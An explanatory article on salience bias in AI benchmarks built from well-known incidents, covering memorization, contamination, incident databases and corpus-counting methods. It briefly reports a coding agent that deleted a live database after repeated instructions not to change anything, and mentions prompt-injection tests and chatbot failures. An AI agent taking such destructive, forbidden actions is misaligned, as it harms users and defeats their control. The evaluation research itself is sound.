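# Salience Bias in AI Evaluations Built from Well-Known Historical Incidents

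## How famous cases distort a test

Salience bias in AI evaluation is the error in a test result that arises when widely reported events make up too much of the test. It affects tests built from past events, such as accidents, court decisions, software vulnerabilities or failures of earlier AI systems. Each event, or case, becomes a question whose answer the tester already knows. For example, *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 incident reports from five cloud computing services, gave language models the title and a short summary of each outage, and asked for the root cause. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the facts of 30 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked how the court would rule.

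Real cases appeal to testers because the situations are realistic and the answers are already known. But testers can only use cases that somebody wrote about, and language models learn from what people write, so a model may have seen the case in training.

### What a model may already know

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains for lawyers that a language model continues a prompt with a probable sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), using a probability distribution it learned from training text. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, when the developer runs an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts billions of numerical parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The model does not keep a separate collection of the documents afterwards, so anything it retains about a particular accident is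 in the parameters.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) divides what a model retains into unintended memorization, which is information about the specific training data, and generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data. The paper gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that later produces the right number may have stored that line or may have learned to multiply, and the output alone doesn't show which. In a test about accidents, generalization would be knowing that a vessel with a blocked relief valve can burst, while memorization would be knowing that a particular vessel at a particular plant burst for that reason.

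Morris and colleagues measure how much of a text a model has memorized by how much shorter the text's encoding can be with that model than with a reference model of the language in general. The models they trained could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorized less of individual samples and learned more general patterns. A document that appears once among trillions of words will therefore often leave little trace, while a case retold in thousands of articles is more likely to be remembered. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that models answered factual questions more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer.

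The prominence of a case is how much people have publicly written about it, while its exposure is how often it appears in a particular model's training text. Testers can usually estimate prominence but seldom see exposure. The two tend to go together. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong correlation between exposure in the fully open OLMo training corpus and popularity on Wikipedia, though for entities, with events left to future work.

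Contamination is the presence in training text of test items, or of material that gives away their answers. The second kind matters most for historical cases. If a tester writes a new question about an old refinery fire and keeps it offline, a search of the training text for the question's wording would find nothing. But the investigators' report, newspaper stories and court filings have been online for years, and any of them may contain the answer.

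In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) use the term derivative contamination for cases where a test item stayed private but its source documents were in the training text. Their example is a private clinical-genomics test written from published case reports. They also describe temporal contamination, where an item asks for a prediction of something that had already happened and been reported when the developer gathered the training text. Keeping the test private prevents neither kind. They regard derivative contamination as endemic in law, cybersecurity and clinical genomics, because in those fields someone has to document the truth publicly before a tester can use it. Deleting leaked questions from the training text does not help much either, because paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can remain, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented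 Education* (2026) argues.

The obvious defence is to use post-cutoff cases, which happened, or first became public, after the model's training cutoff. The cutoff is the date after which the model's training text contains little or nothing, though in practice it is more gradual than abrupt. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ordered 9,000 questions about financial facts by the month each fact became public, from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau to each model's monthly accuracy, and report the months when the decline starts and ends. They built this measure partly because the cutoff dates that vendors disclose vary in scope and definition.

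Those dates can be too late or too early. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) puts the end of reliable knowledge at September 2023, although the declared cutoff was July 2024. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a possible case of a cutoff that was too early. They told a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, that its knowledge ran to November, and it then gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. (They concede that it may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.) They recommend a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff or, as a strict limit, the model's release date. Raina and colleagues used only judgments published from April 2025 onward, because their early experiments had shown that models memorize court cases, "especially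 popular ones". But the model they tested, GPT-5.4, has a stated cutoff of August 31, 2025, so its training data could include part of the set.

### Two effects that look alike

A model may score differently on famous cases for two quite separate reasons, and a single accuracy figure mixes them.

Famous cases differ in kind from ordinary ones. In *Uneven patterns of cross-border media coverage following natural disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2026) tracked 2,662 disasters through 135 million news articles from 123 countries. In the three days after an earthquake, foreign coverage of the affected country rose on average more than ten times as much as after a flood. After a drought, it did not measurably rise. Disasters that killed 100 people or more drew clearly more coverage than those that killed fewer than ten, but the groups in between did not differ reliably from the group with the fewest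 deaths. A test that draws on well-covered disasters will therefore contain many deadly earthquakes and few droughts.

Cases that reach a test also tend to have a settled cause. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, has published summaries with a probable cause for 94 serious incidents. Companies reported more than 500 in the first five years of the agency's reporting rule, so the summaries cover fewer than one in five, though full investigations cover some others. Testers have good reason to prefer documented incidents. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of AI agents, for example, draws on some incidents that ended in court rulings or settlements.

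These differences could raise or lower the score. A thorough public report should make the question easier because it gives the tester more evidence to put in the prompt. But a disaster that killed hundreds may also have had a long, complicated chain of causes, which should make the question harder.

The other reason is that models tend to recall more about famous cases. Dahl and colleagues tested four models on random samples of US federal court cases and found that the models were more accurate on more salient cases and more prominent courts. The effect varies by model. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted three models to list all the facts they could about Wikipedia subjects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 produced a larger share of the documented facts for the most popular subjects, while Llama 4 Scout produced few at any level of popularity.

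For plain factual questions, exposure to relevant documents in pretraining itself raises a model's accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways whether questions about obscure things are simply harder. First, they looked at human raters who had the relevant background text. The humans were most accurate on the questions with the fewest pretraining documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. Second, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents and hardly changed on those that had few.

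Diagnosing an accident from a description uses memory less directly. To answer from memory, the model must recognize which real case the description refers to and recall facts about it that the prompt doesn't contain. The retraining result therefore does not automatically apply to every test built from incidents. But a model that can do both can name the cause of the accident without working it out.

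### The size of the error

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) borrows an approach from survey statistics. It treats the complete set of things to be evaluated as a finite population with a true average score, and the graded items as a sample from that population. For a test built from incidents, the target population is all the cases the test is meant to support a conclusion about.

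Divide that population into strata, groups of cases with similar prominence. For each stratum $s$, let $q_s$ be its share of the test, $p_s$ its share of the target population, and $a_s$ the model's accuracy on its cases. The raw test score is the sum of $q_s a_s$ and the population average is the sum of $p_s a_s$. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_s (q_s - p_s)\, a_s$$

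Both sets of shares add up to one, so the differences $q_s - p_s$ add up to zero. The bias is therefore zero if the model is equally accurate in every stratum, however skewed the test is. It is also zero if the test has the same mix of strata as the population. So salience bias requires both a skewed selection and accuracy that varies with prominence. The formula also assumes that the test cases within each stratum are typical of that stratum, which the tester has to ensure when drawing them.

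To see how large the error can get, suppose a test asks for the causes of industrial accidents, and that 1% of all accidents are famous, 9% had moderate press coverage and 90% are obscure. Most of the test's 200 items are about famous accidents because those were easiest to find.

| Stratum (invented figures) | Share of population | Items in test | Share of test | Accuracy | Contribution to bias |
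|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1% | 120 | 60% | 90% | +53.1 points |
| Moderately reported | 9% | 60 | 30% | 70% | +14.7 points |
| Obscure | 90% | 20 | 10% | 50% | −40.0 points |

The model answers 108, 42 and 10 items correctly in the three groups, for a raw score of 160 out of 200, or 80%. Weighting its accuracy in each group by that group's share of the population gives an average of 0.01 × 90 + 0.09 × 70 + 0.90 × 50, or 52.2%. The raw score is therefore biased upward by 27.8 percentage points.

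Salience bias can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model is right 60% of the time in every stratum. It scores 60% on this test, 20 points below the first model, but over the whole population it is more accurate, at 60% against 52.2%. A buyer who relied on the raw score would choose the first model, which is less accurate on nine accidents in ten.

Adding more items of the same sort would not help. With 2,000 items in the same proportions and the same accuracies, the raw score would still be 80%, but with a narrower margin of error. Kawano and colleagues demonstrate this using conversations in which users had graded every response. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the rest, then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95%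 of the time.

### Past cases and new cases

The figure of 52.2% is the model's average accuracy over all the accidents that have already happened. Sometimes that is what a tester wants to know. A lawyer who uses a model to look up old decisions benefits from its memory of them, so there is no reason to discount that memory. Even then, the mix of cases in the test should match what users ask about. If they mostly ask about landmark decisions, those decisions should make up a large share of the test.

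More often the tester wants to know how accurate the model will be on a case that nobody has written about yet. An engineer asks a model about an outage while it is happening, before there is a report to remember. The same is true of cases that later become famous. On February 1, 2025, a fire at the PBF Energy refinery in Martinez, California, caused damage that the company put at about $924 million. In a summary published in February 2026, the Chemical Safety Board said that contract workers had mistakenly opened a pipe flange on an active system. A model trained on that summary may now answer a test question about Martinez from memory, but no model consulted on the day of the fire could have done so.

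To see how far apart the two quantities are, split the accuracy in each stratum into $a_s = b_s + m_s$, where $b_s$ is the accuracy the model would reach had it read nothing about the cases and $m_s$ is what memory adds. If the future brings the same mix of cases as the past, accuracy on new cases is the sum of $p_s b_s$. The raw score exceeds it by

$$\sum_s (q_s - p_s)\, b_s + \sum_s q_s m_s$$

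The first sum comes from the difference in kind between the test cases and the population, and the second comes from memory. Giving each stratum its proper weight removes the first sum but only shrinks the second, to the sum of $p_s m_s$, because the model may remember obscure cases as well. In the invented example, if the strata are equally hard and memory adds nothing on obscure accidents, accuracy on new accidents is 50%, close to the population average. If short reports of the obscure accidents are online and memory supplies 10 of those 50 points, the same 200 answers correspond to an accuracy of 40% on new accidents.

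Finance researchers have met this problem in backtests, which ask a model to predict events whose outcomes are already known. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that when the test dates fall inside the training period, the score mixes economic reasoning with recall of what happened, with no way to separate them. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, write that such a test "grades recall while claiming to grade foresight". They add that the problem returns with each new model, since events that were in the future for last year's models are covered in this year's training text. According to Paleka and colleagues, the cleanest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait, which can take months or years. The nearest substitute is to use events from after the model's training cutoff, but there are few of these for a recent model.

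Past cases also give a model advantages besides memory. Raina and colleagues note that their prompts state the facts as the court saw them after hearing both parties. Tran and colleagues started from reviews that engineers wrote after each outage, kept only what was known when the incident was first reported, and deleted sentences that revealed the cause. An engineer in the middle of an outage has no such edited summary to give the model, so a test may overstate accuracy on new cases even if the model remembers none of the old ones.

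## Trace how cases reached the list

A tester can count the famous cases in a test, but the bias also depends on how common such cases are in the target population, which usually nobody has counted. The first task is therefore to write down every filter between an event and a test item. There are at least four: someone has to notice the event, someone has to report it publicly, an editor or a program has to enter it in a database, and the test's author has to choose it, often because its answer is clear.

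A case's inclusion probability is the chance that it passes every filter. It equals the product of the filters' pass rates, with each rate measured only among the cases that passed all earlier filters.

| Filter (invented pass rates) | Severe incident | Minor incident | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Someone reports it publicly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| It enters a database | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
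| The author chooses it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| All four | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 400 |

Each filter passes severe incidents at no more than eight times the rate of minor ones, but together the filters pass them at 400 times the rate. If 1,000 of 100,000 incidents were severe (1%), the test would contain about 80 severe incidents and 20 minor ones.

In the notation of the bias formula, let $\pi_s$ be the inclusion probability in stratum $s$. The expected share of the test is then roughly

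$$q_s = \frac{p_s \pi_s}{\sum_t p_t \pi_t}$$

Only the ratios between inclusion probabilities matter here.

Testers can measure the last filter themselves if they log every candidate, including the rejected ones, with its severity and why they kept or rejected it. For the earlier filters, they have to find out how other people compiled the list.

### Lists compiled from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of events in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news story or other document through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, a causal role for the AI system, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. Editors normally exclude model errors that had no consequences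 and ordinary service outages. When several sources are equally good, they base the record on the earliest one without a paywall. Articles without a paywall are probably also the easiest for a model's developer to collect as training text.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the archive as a census. They expect it to contain too many spectacular events and too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and too few harms to marginalized groups, harms inside private organizations, and harms "unfolding as ordinary administration". Some administrative failures do become famous, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but that one helped bring down a government. The authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused families of fraud.

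Few people submit reports to the AI Incident Database. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, credit 96 named submitters with more than 3,300 reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and found that most submitters had sent in a single report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The interests of that handful can shape the list. The database had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and Richards and colleagues suspect this may be because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

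The list also changes when an editor searches somewhere new. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 incidents added between February and April 2026. During that period, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe for events the database had missed. One was a 2023 video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, reportedly manipulated with AI. A tester who downloaded the list in May would have found more Balkan scams than one who downloaded it in January, although most of the added scams were old. Similarly, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in reports for 2022 to data collection rather than a real fall in incidents.

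Richards and colleagues advise against using the number of reports attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58 in the data they downloaded, as a measure of its prominence. Often a single submitter adds most of the reports, and one such submitter told them that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything or when time ran out. The counts are more useful for auditing the list itself. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to rankings of submitters and outlets and to a chart of the delay between each incident and its first report.

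The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, automates the same work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and events that are neither. The OECD reports about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Another model summarizes each event from the three articles whose outlets rank highest in their countries.

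The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, because the system would probably classify later ones as a separate event. Investigators often establish a cause months or years after an incident, so anyone testing diagnosis needs a later source for the correct answer.

Automation makes the list less dependent on volunteers, but the list still depends on what newsrooms cover. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably holds only a subset of all incidents, and plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions. What newsrooms cover also changes over time, so a test built from one year's incidents will reflect that year's news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some took a growing share of coverage while others declined.

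Reliance on the press also limits what people can learn from a case. Richards and colleagues agree with several earlier studies that news reports contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a failure. They instead use the database to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to failures. Paeth and colleagues, who help run the database, agree that editors often cannot learn how the system was configured or how many people it harmed, and add that editors could not learn some of these facts even if reporting were mandatory.

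Test authors narrow the list further when they ask for the technical cause of a failure, because only thoroughly investigated cases have an answer, and those tend to be famous. Richards and colleagues give the example of the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle. Regulators published detailed reports on that crash, and a researcher used these and other public accounts to identify 24 sources of risk. Most incidents in the database have no such reports.

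### Measured skew in coverage

Researchers have measured how uneven coverage is for a few kinds of event. Fetzer and Garg's comparison of earthquakes and floods showed that coverage can depend strongly on the type of event. It also depends on the country, and Wikipedia's lists of notable events cover countries very unevenly.

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, built a test of factual recall from Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events year by year. They covered 22 countries from 2015 to April 2025. Dividing their event counts by the 2015 populations they give produces these rates for six of the countries:

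| Country | Listed events | Population (millions) | Events per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 961 | 4.6 | 208 |
| United Kingdom | 4,466 | 65.1 | 69 |
| United States | 3,843 | 320.7 | 12 |
| DR Congo | 185 | 81.0 | 2.3 |
| Nigeria | 319 | 190.7 | 1.7 |
| India | 852 | 1,328.0 | 0.6 |

Population is only a rough guide to how many notable events a country has had, since nobody knows the true number. Still, New Zealand seems unlikely to have had more than India. Language probably explains some of the difference, though English is also the official language of Nigeria.

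The United States and the United Kingdom have 8% of the 22 countries' combined population but 43% of their listed events. The two countries' share rose slightly, to 47% of the English-language questions about individual countries, because Almeida and colleagues could write questions only about events whose cited sources they could still retrieve.

Accuracy also varied by country. On events before 2023, which predate the training cutoffs of all nine models tested, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for nine of the countries than for the United States. Average accuracy rose with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match) but was almost unrelated to its population (0.15). TiEBe therefore meets both conditions for salience bias if its target population is notable events around the world. A single average over all its questions probably overstates how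 much models know about events in most countries.

### Registers that do not depend on the news

Some lists admit cases whether or not a journalist finds them interesting. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers and others can confidentially report mistakes and near misses. Many of these events would never have reached the press. But reporting is voluntary, so a case enters only if somebody involved noticed the problem and chose to report it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites NASA's statement that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often such events happen. It also cites a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that disclosure laws skew its contents.

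Court dockets come closer to being complete. A court normally gives every case a number when someone files it, whether or not anyone ever writes about it. This makes random samples possible, such as the ones Dahl and colleagues drew from the US federal courts. But dockets omit disputes that the parties settled before filing and those that people didn't file because they couldn't afford a lawyer. A random sample from a docket supports conclusions about filed cases, and a tester who wants to generalize to all disputes has to account for the ones that were never filed.

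No comparable register exists yet for AI failures, so tests and catalogues have relied on public disclosures. Two recent collections show how much one can conclude from them.

### RealHarm

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether content moderation systems would have caught real chatbot failures. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites, and kept 68 conversations. An incident qualified only if it involved a text chatbot, could harm the organization that deployed it, and was supported by credible evidence. All or much of the conversation also had to be public, which probably favours exchanges that users posted as screenshots and many people shared. The 68 include a conversation with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016 for racist posts.

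The team then wrote a safe version of each conversation by replacing the chatbot's bad answers, and ran ten moderation systems on both sets. They also tried three general-purpose language models, which they gave descriptions of the hazards to look for. Some of the results were:

| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
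| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, as moderator | 61 | 5 |

(The counts are a better guide than the false positive rates printed in the paper, which are shares of all flagged conversations and not of the safe ones.)

These results indicate that several moderation systems available in early 2025 would have missed many documented failures. They don't establish what fraction of all chatbot failures the systems would miss, because the set excludes failures that companies kept private. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that, because the set is also small, it shouldn't be used as a quantitative benchmark. With 68 conversations, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, before accounting for selection bias.

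Selection also affected the team's findings about harm. Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of incidents, and the team thinks its reliance on public reports probably influenced that figure. A failure is unlikely to damage a reputation if nobody publicizes it.

Another reason for caution about GPT-4o's lead is that the unsafe conversations were already public, while the safe versions were new. A language model trained on text about Tay might therefore tell the two apart partly by familiarity. Le Jeune and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

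### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues catalogued failures of AI agents, which act through software tools and delegated permissions. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging 115 duplicates. They kept another 52 leads out of the registry because they could not retrieve supporting evidence.

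Press attention is only one of the filters here. Much of the material comes from security researchers, who publish vulnerabilities they found or attacks they demonstrated. Only 5 of these 285 records involved actual harm to someone, compared with 179 of the other 202, which were attacks observed in use or failures without an attacker. The overall share of harmful events, 38%, therefore depends mostly on the mix of sources. If more researchers had published demonstrations, the share would have been lower even if agents were no safer.

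A single source can noticeably change the share of records that involve harm. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved harm. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. Kumar and colleagues present these recalculated shares as tests of how much the result depends on its sources, not as corrected estimates.

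The registry is more informative about what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a test in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns to an agent. They matched InjecAgent's 1,054 cases to the registry's 12 "attack surfaces", meaning the kinds of system or component involved in a failure, and found that the cases covered only three. Every InjecAgent case also involves an attacker, whereas the registry has 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which did real harm. Agents can evidently cause damage without an attacker, as in July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes.

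That conclusion holds despite the biased selection, because a few well-documented cases are enough to show that a kind of failure happens. Kumar and colleagues say that their record counts cannot establish how often it happens or how many test items it deserves. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which they consider a conflict of interest relevant to how they collected and labelled cases.

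### Estimating what two lists miss

When two lists cover the same kind of event, their overlap gives a rough idea of how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 60 appear on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 150 cases, or 40%. If it contains the same 40% of all cases, then its 200 cases are 40% of the total, which must be 500:

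$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{60} = 500$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two lists and $m$ is the overlap. Together the lists contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different cases, so the estimate implies that another 210 are on neither list.

Generalizing from 40% of the second list to 40% of all cases is the weak step, because it is valid only if being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. That isn't true when both lists are drawn from the same news, since a widely covered case is likely to be on both and an unreported case is on neither.

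Suppose 2,000 cases happened and the press reported 500 of them. The first list includes 40% of the reported cases and the second includes 30%, independently of each other, and neither includes any unreported cases. The lists then have 200 and 150 cases with 60 in common, as before, so the estimate is again 500. That matches the number of reported cases but is only a quarter of the true total.

More generally, let $a$ and $b$ be a case's chances of entering the first and the second list, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ over all $N$ cases. For large lists the estimate comes to about

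$$\hat{N} \approx N \, \frac{\bar a \, \bar b}{\bar a \, \bar b + \mathrm{cov}(a, b)}$$

The covariance is positive when cases likely to enter one list are also likely to enter the other, and the estimate is then too low. In the example, the averages are 0.1 and 0.075 and the covariance is 0.0225, so the estimate is 500 instead of 2,000. An estimate from the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would have this problem, since both draw mainly on the news. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about the duplicates in their registry, which can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

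Other errors raise the estimate. If one list covers mainly English-language reports and the other mainly Balkan ones, few cases will appear on both and the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if a tester fails to recognize that two records describe the same event. Missing 10 of the 60 matches, for example, raises the estimate from 500 to 600.

It helps to pair lists compiled from different sources, such as a news archive and a court docket, and to estimate the total for each stratum separately. These totals give the population shares $p_s$ used in the bias formula. Estimates for the obscure strata will be the least certain, because the lists often share only a handful of those cases. If two lists contain 20 and 15 minor incidents with two in common, the estimate is 150, but with one in common it would be 300, and with three it would be 100.

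## Count how often a case appears in training text

To sort cases into strata, a tester needs a number for each one. The most direct measure is exposure, but a tester can count it only if the model's developer has published the training text. The Allen Institute for AI has published all the training text of its OLMo models. Most developers publish nothing comparable, so a tester of their models needs a proxy for exposure, such as Wikipedia page views.

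### A counting procedure for open training text

Counting starts with a list of the names people use for the case. An accident may be known by its town, plant, operator or date, and a court decision by either party's name or a docket number. Software vulnerabilities are easier to count because most have a unique identifier. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, is also called CVE-2014-0160, a string that refers to nothing else.

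The next step is to drop the names that often mean something else, because a longer list can make the count worse. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding passages about 1,000 subjects in English Wikipedia. Searches that included a subject's aliases did worse than searches for its main name alone, because the aliases brought in so much unrelated text. "Buffalo", for example, can be a city, a football team or an animal. In the largest sets of results, 84% of the passages from a case-sensitive search for the main name were about the right subject, compared with 27% for a search that included aliases and ignored capital letters.

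*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* first filters out ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, by giving GPT-4.1 each subject's aliases and asking which ones refer exclusively to that subject. A tester with 200 cases can do the same and check the answers by hand.

If a remaining name refers to more than one thing, the tester counts only documents that also contain a second term, such as a place, a date or a party involved. In an invented example, a chemical plant run by a company called Norvane explodes at Calder Point. Calder Point also has a marina, so the tester counts only documents that mention both Calder Point and Norvane.

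The number of documents that mention a case is a better measure than the total number of mentions. A single investigation report on a plant accident might name the plant 300 times, and counting mentions would give that report as much weight as 300 news stories that each name the plant once.

The next step is to remove duplicates, which are common in web text. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile, an open training corpus from 2020, are duplicates. Without this step, a story syndicated 400 times could count as 400 separate stories. The number of copies is still worth recording, because a model trained on all of them may recall the story better.

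Finally, read a random sample of the matching documents and note how many are really about the case. In the invented example, the counts are:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Documents that mention Calder Point | 16,500 |
| Documents that also mention Norvane | 1,900 |
| After removing duplicates | 1,200 |
| About the explosion, in a sample of 50 | 35 |
| Corrected count (1,200 × 35/50) | 840 |
| $\log_{10}(1 + 840)$ | 2.92 |

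The other 15 documents in the sample were job advertisements and company reports about the same plant.

The last row puts the count on a logarithmic scale because counts can range from zero to millions. The step from 10 documents to 100 also probably matters about as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Adding 1 to the count before taking the logarithm gives a case with no documents a value of 0. Whole numbers on this scale make convenient boundaries between strata.

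On the logarithmic scale, small errors in the count hardly matter. With 35 of 50 documents, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true count probably lies between 690 and 990, or between 2.84 and 3.00 on the scale. A sample of ten would often be enough. If seven of the ten were about the case, the range would be roughly 2.7 to 3.1. For 200 cases, sampling ten documents each instead of 50 would reduce the total from 10,000 documents to 2,000. A tester could also have a language model judge whether each document is about the case, after checking its judgments statistically against people's, as Gottesman and colleagues did with passages.

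The correction is much less reliable when few of the documents are relevant. If 2 of 50 are relevant, the corrected count would be 48, but anything from about 6 to 160 would be plausible. The tester should then tighten the query instead of reading more documents.

The sample shows how many matching documents are irrelevant, but not how many relevant ones the query missed. Researchers can estimate the number missed by collecting some documents about the case in another way, such as from the references of its Wikipedia article, and checking how many contain the required terms. If 15 of 20 do, the 840 documents are about three-quarters of the total, so the total is about 1,120. This estimate will still be too low if the hand-picked documents name the case more clearly than most others do.

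For a test that asks for a cause or a verdict, the tester should also note how many of the sampled documents state the answer. If 20 of the 50 do, about 480 documents in all state it. The number of documents that mention an accident can differ greatly from the number that state its cause, for example when the accident was front-page news for a week but the cause appeared a year later in a technical report. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject of a question and its answer tracked a model's accuracy better than the subject's page views did.

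### Searching trillions of words

Rescanning the whole corpus for every case takes too long. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched for 100 entities in Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus that the Allen Institute published for its OLMo models. A standard program that scans the full text took 20 hours on 64 processors. The same search took 20 minutes with an index built in advance.

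Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that builds its index from a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text, and a suffix array lists the starting points of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the seven-word text "fire at refinery after leak at refinery", the list is:

| Place in list | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
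| 1 | 4 | after leak at refinery |
| 2 | 6 | at refinery |
| 3 | 2 | at refinery after leak at refinery |
| 4 | 1 | fire at refinery after leak at refinery |
| 5 | 5 | leak at refinery |
| 6 | 7 | refinery |
| 7 | 3 | refinery after leak at refinery |

Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always next to each other in the list. "At refinery" occupies places 2 and 3, so it occurs twice, at words 6 and 2. To count a phrase, infini-gram needs only the first and last places where it appears in the list. It finds each by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the place, and repeating with the other half. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

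The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for the entry in the list. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processors, using 10 terabytes of disk. After that, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however common it was, and needed no graphics processor and very little memory.

The list also records where each phrase occurs, so infini-gram can retrieve the documents and search for terms joined by AND and OR, as the counting procedure requires. Its developers host a public website and an API that cover several open corpora, including Dolma and the Pile.

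infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for that interface, describes an option to limit the distance between two terms. It also warns about a trap. When a term in a combined search occurs more than 50,000 times, the service by default looks at only a sample of the occurrences, though users can raise the limit to 500,000. Suppose "explosion" occurs 50 million times. A sample of 50,000 includes one occurrence in a thousand, so a search for "Calder Point" and "explosion" could return zero even if hundreds of documents contain both. "Norvane" is a better second term because it is rare enough for the service to search in full.

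Infini-gram mini, built by Xu and colleagues, needs much less storage than infini-gram. It stores a compressed rearrangement of the text and only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and computes the other entries as needed. Its index is 44% of the size of the text, while Xu and colleagues put infini-gram's at about six times the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes with 50 days of work on a single 128-processor machine. The text includes three early-2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers draw training text.

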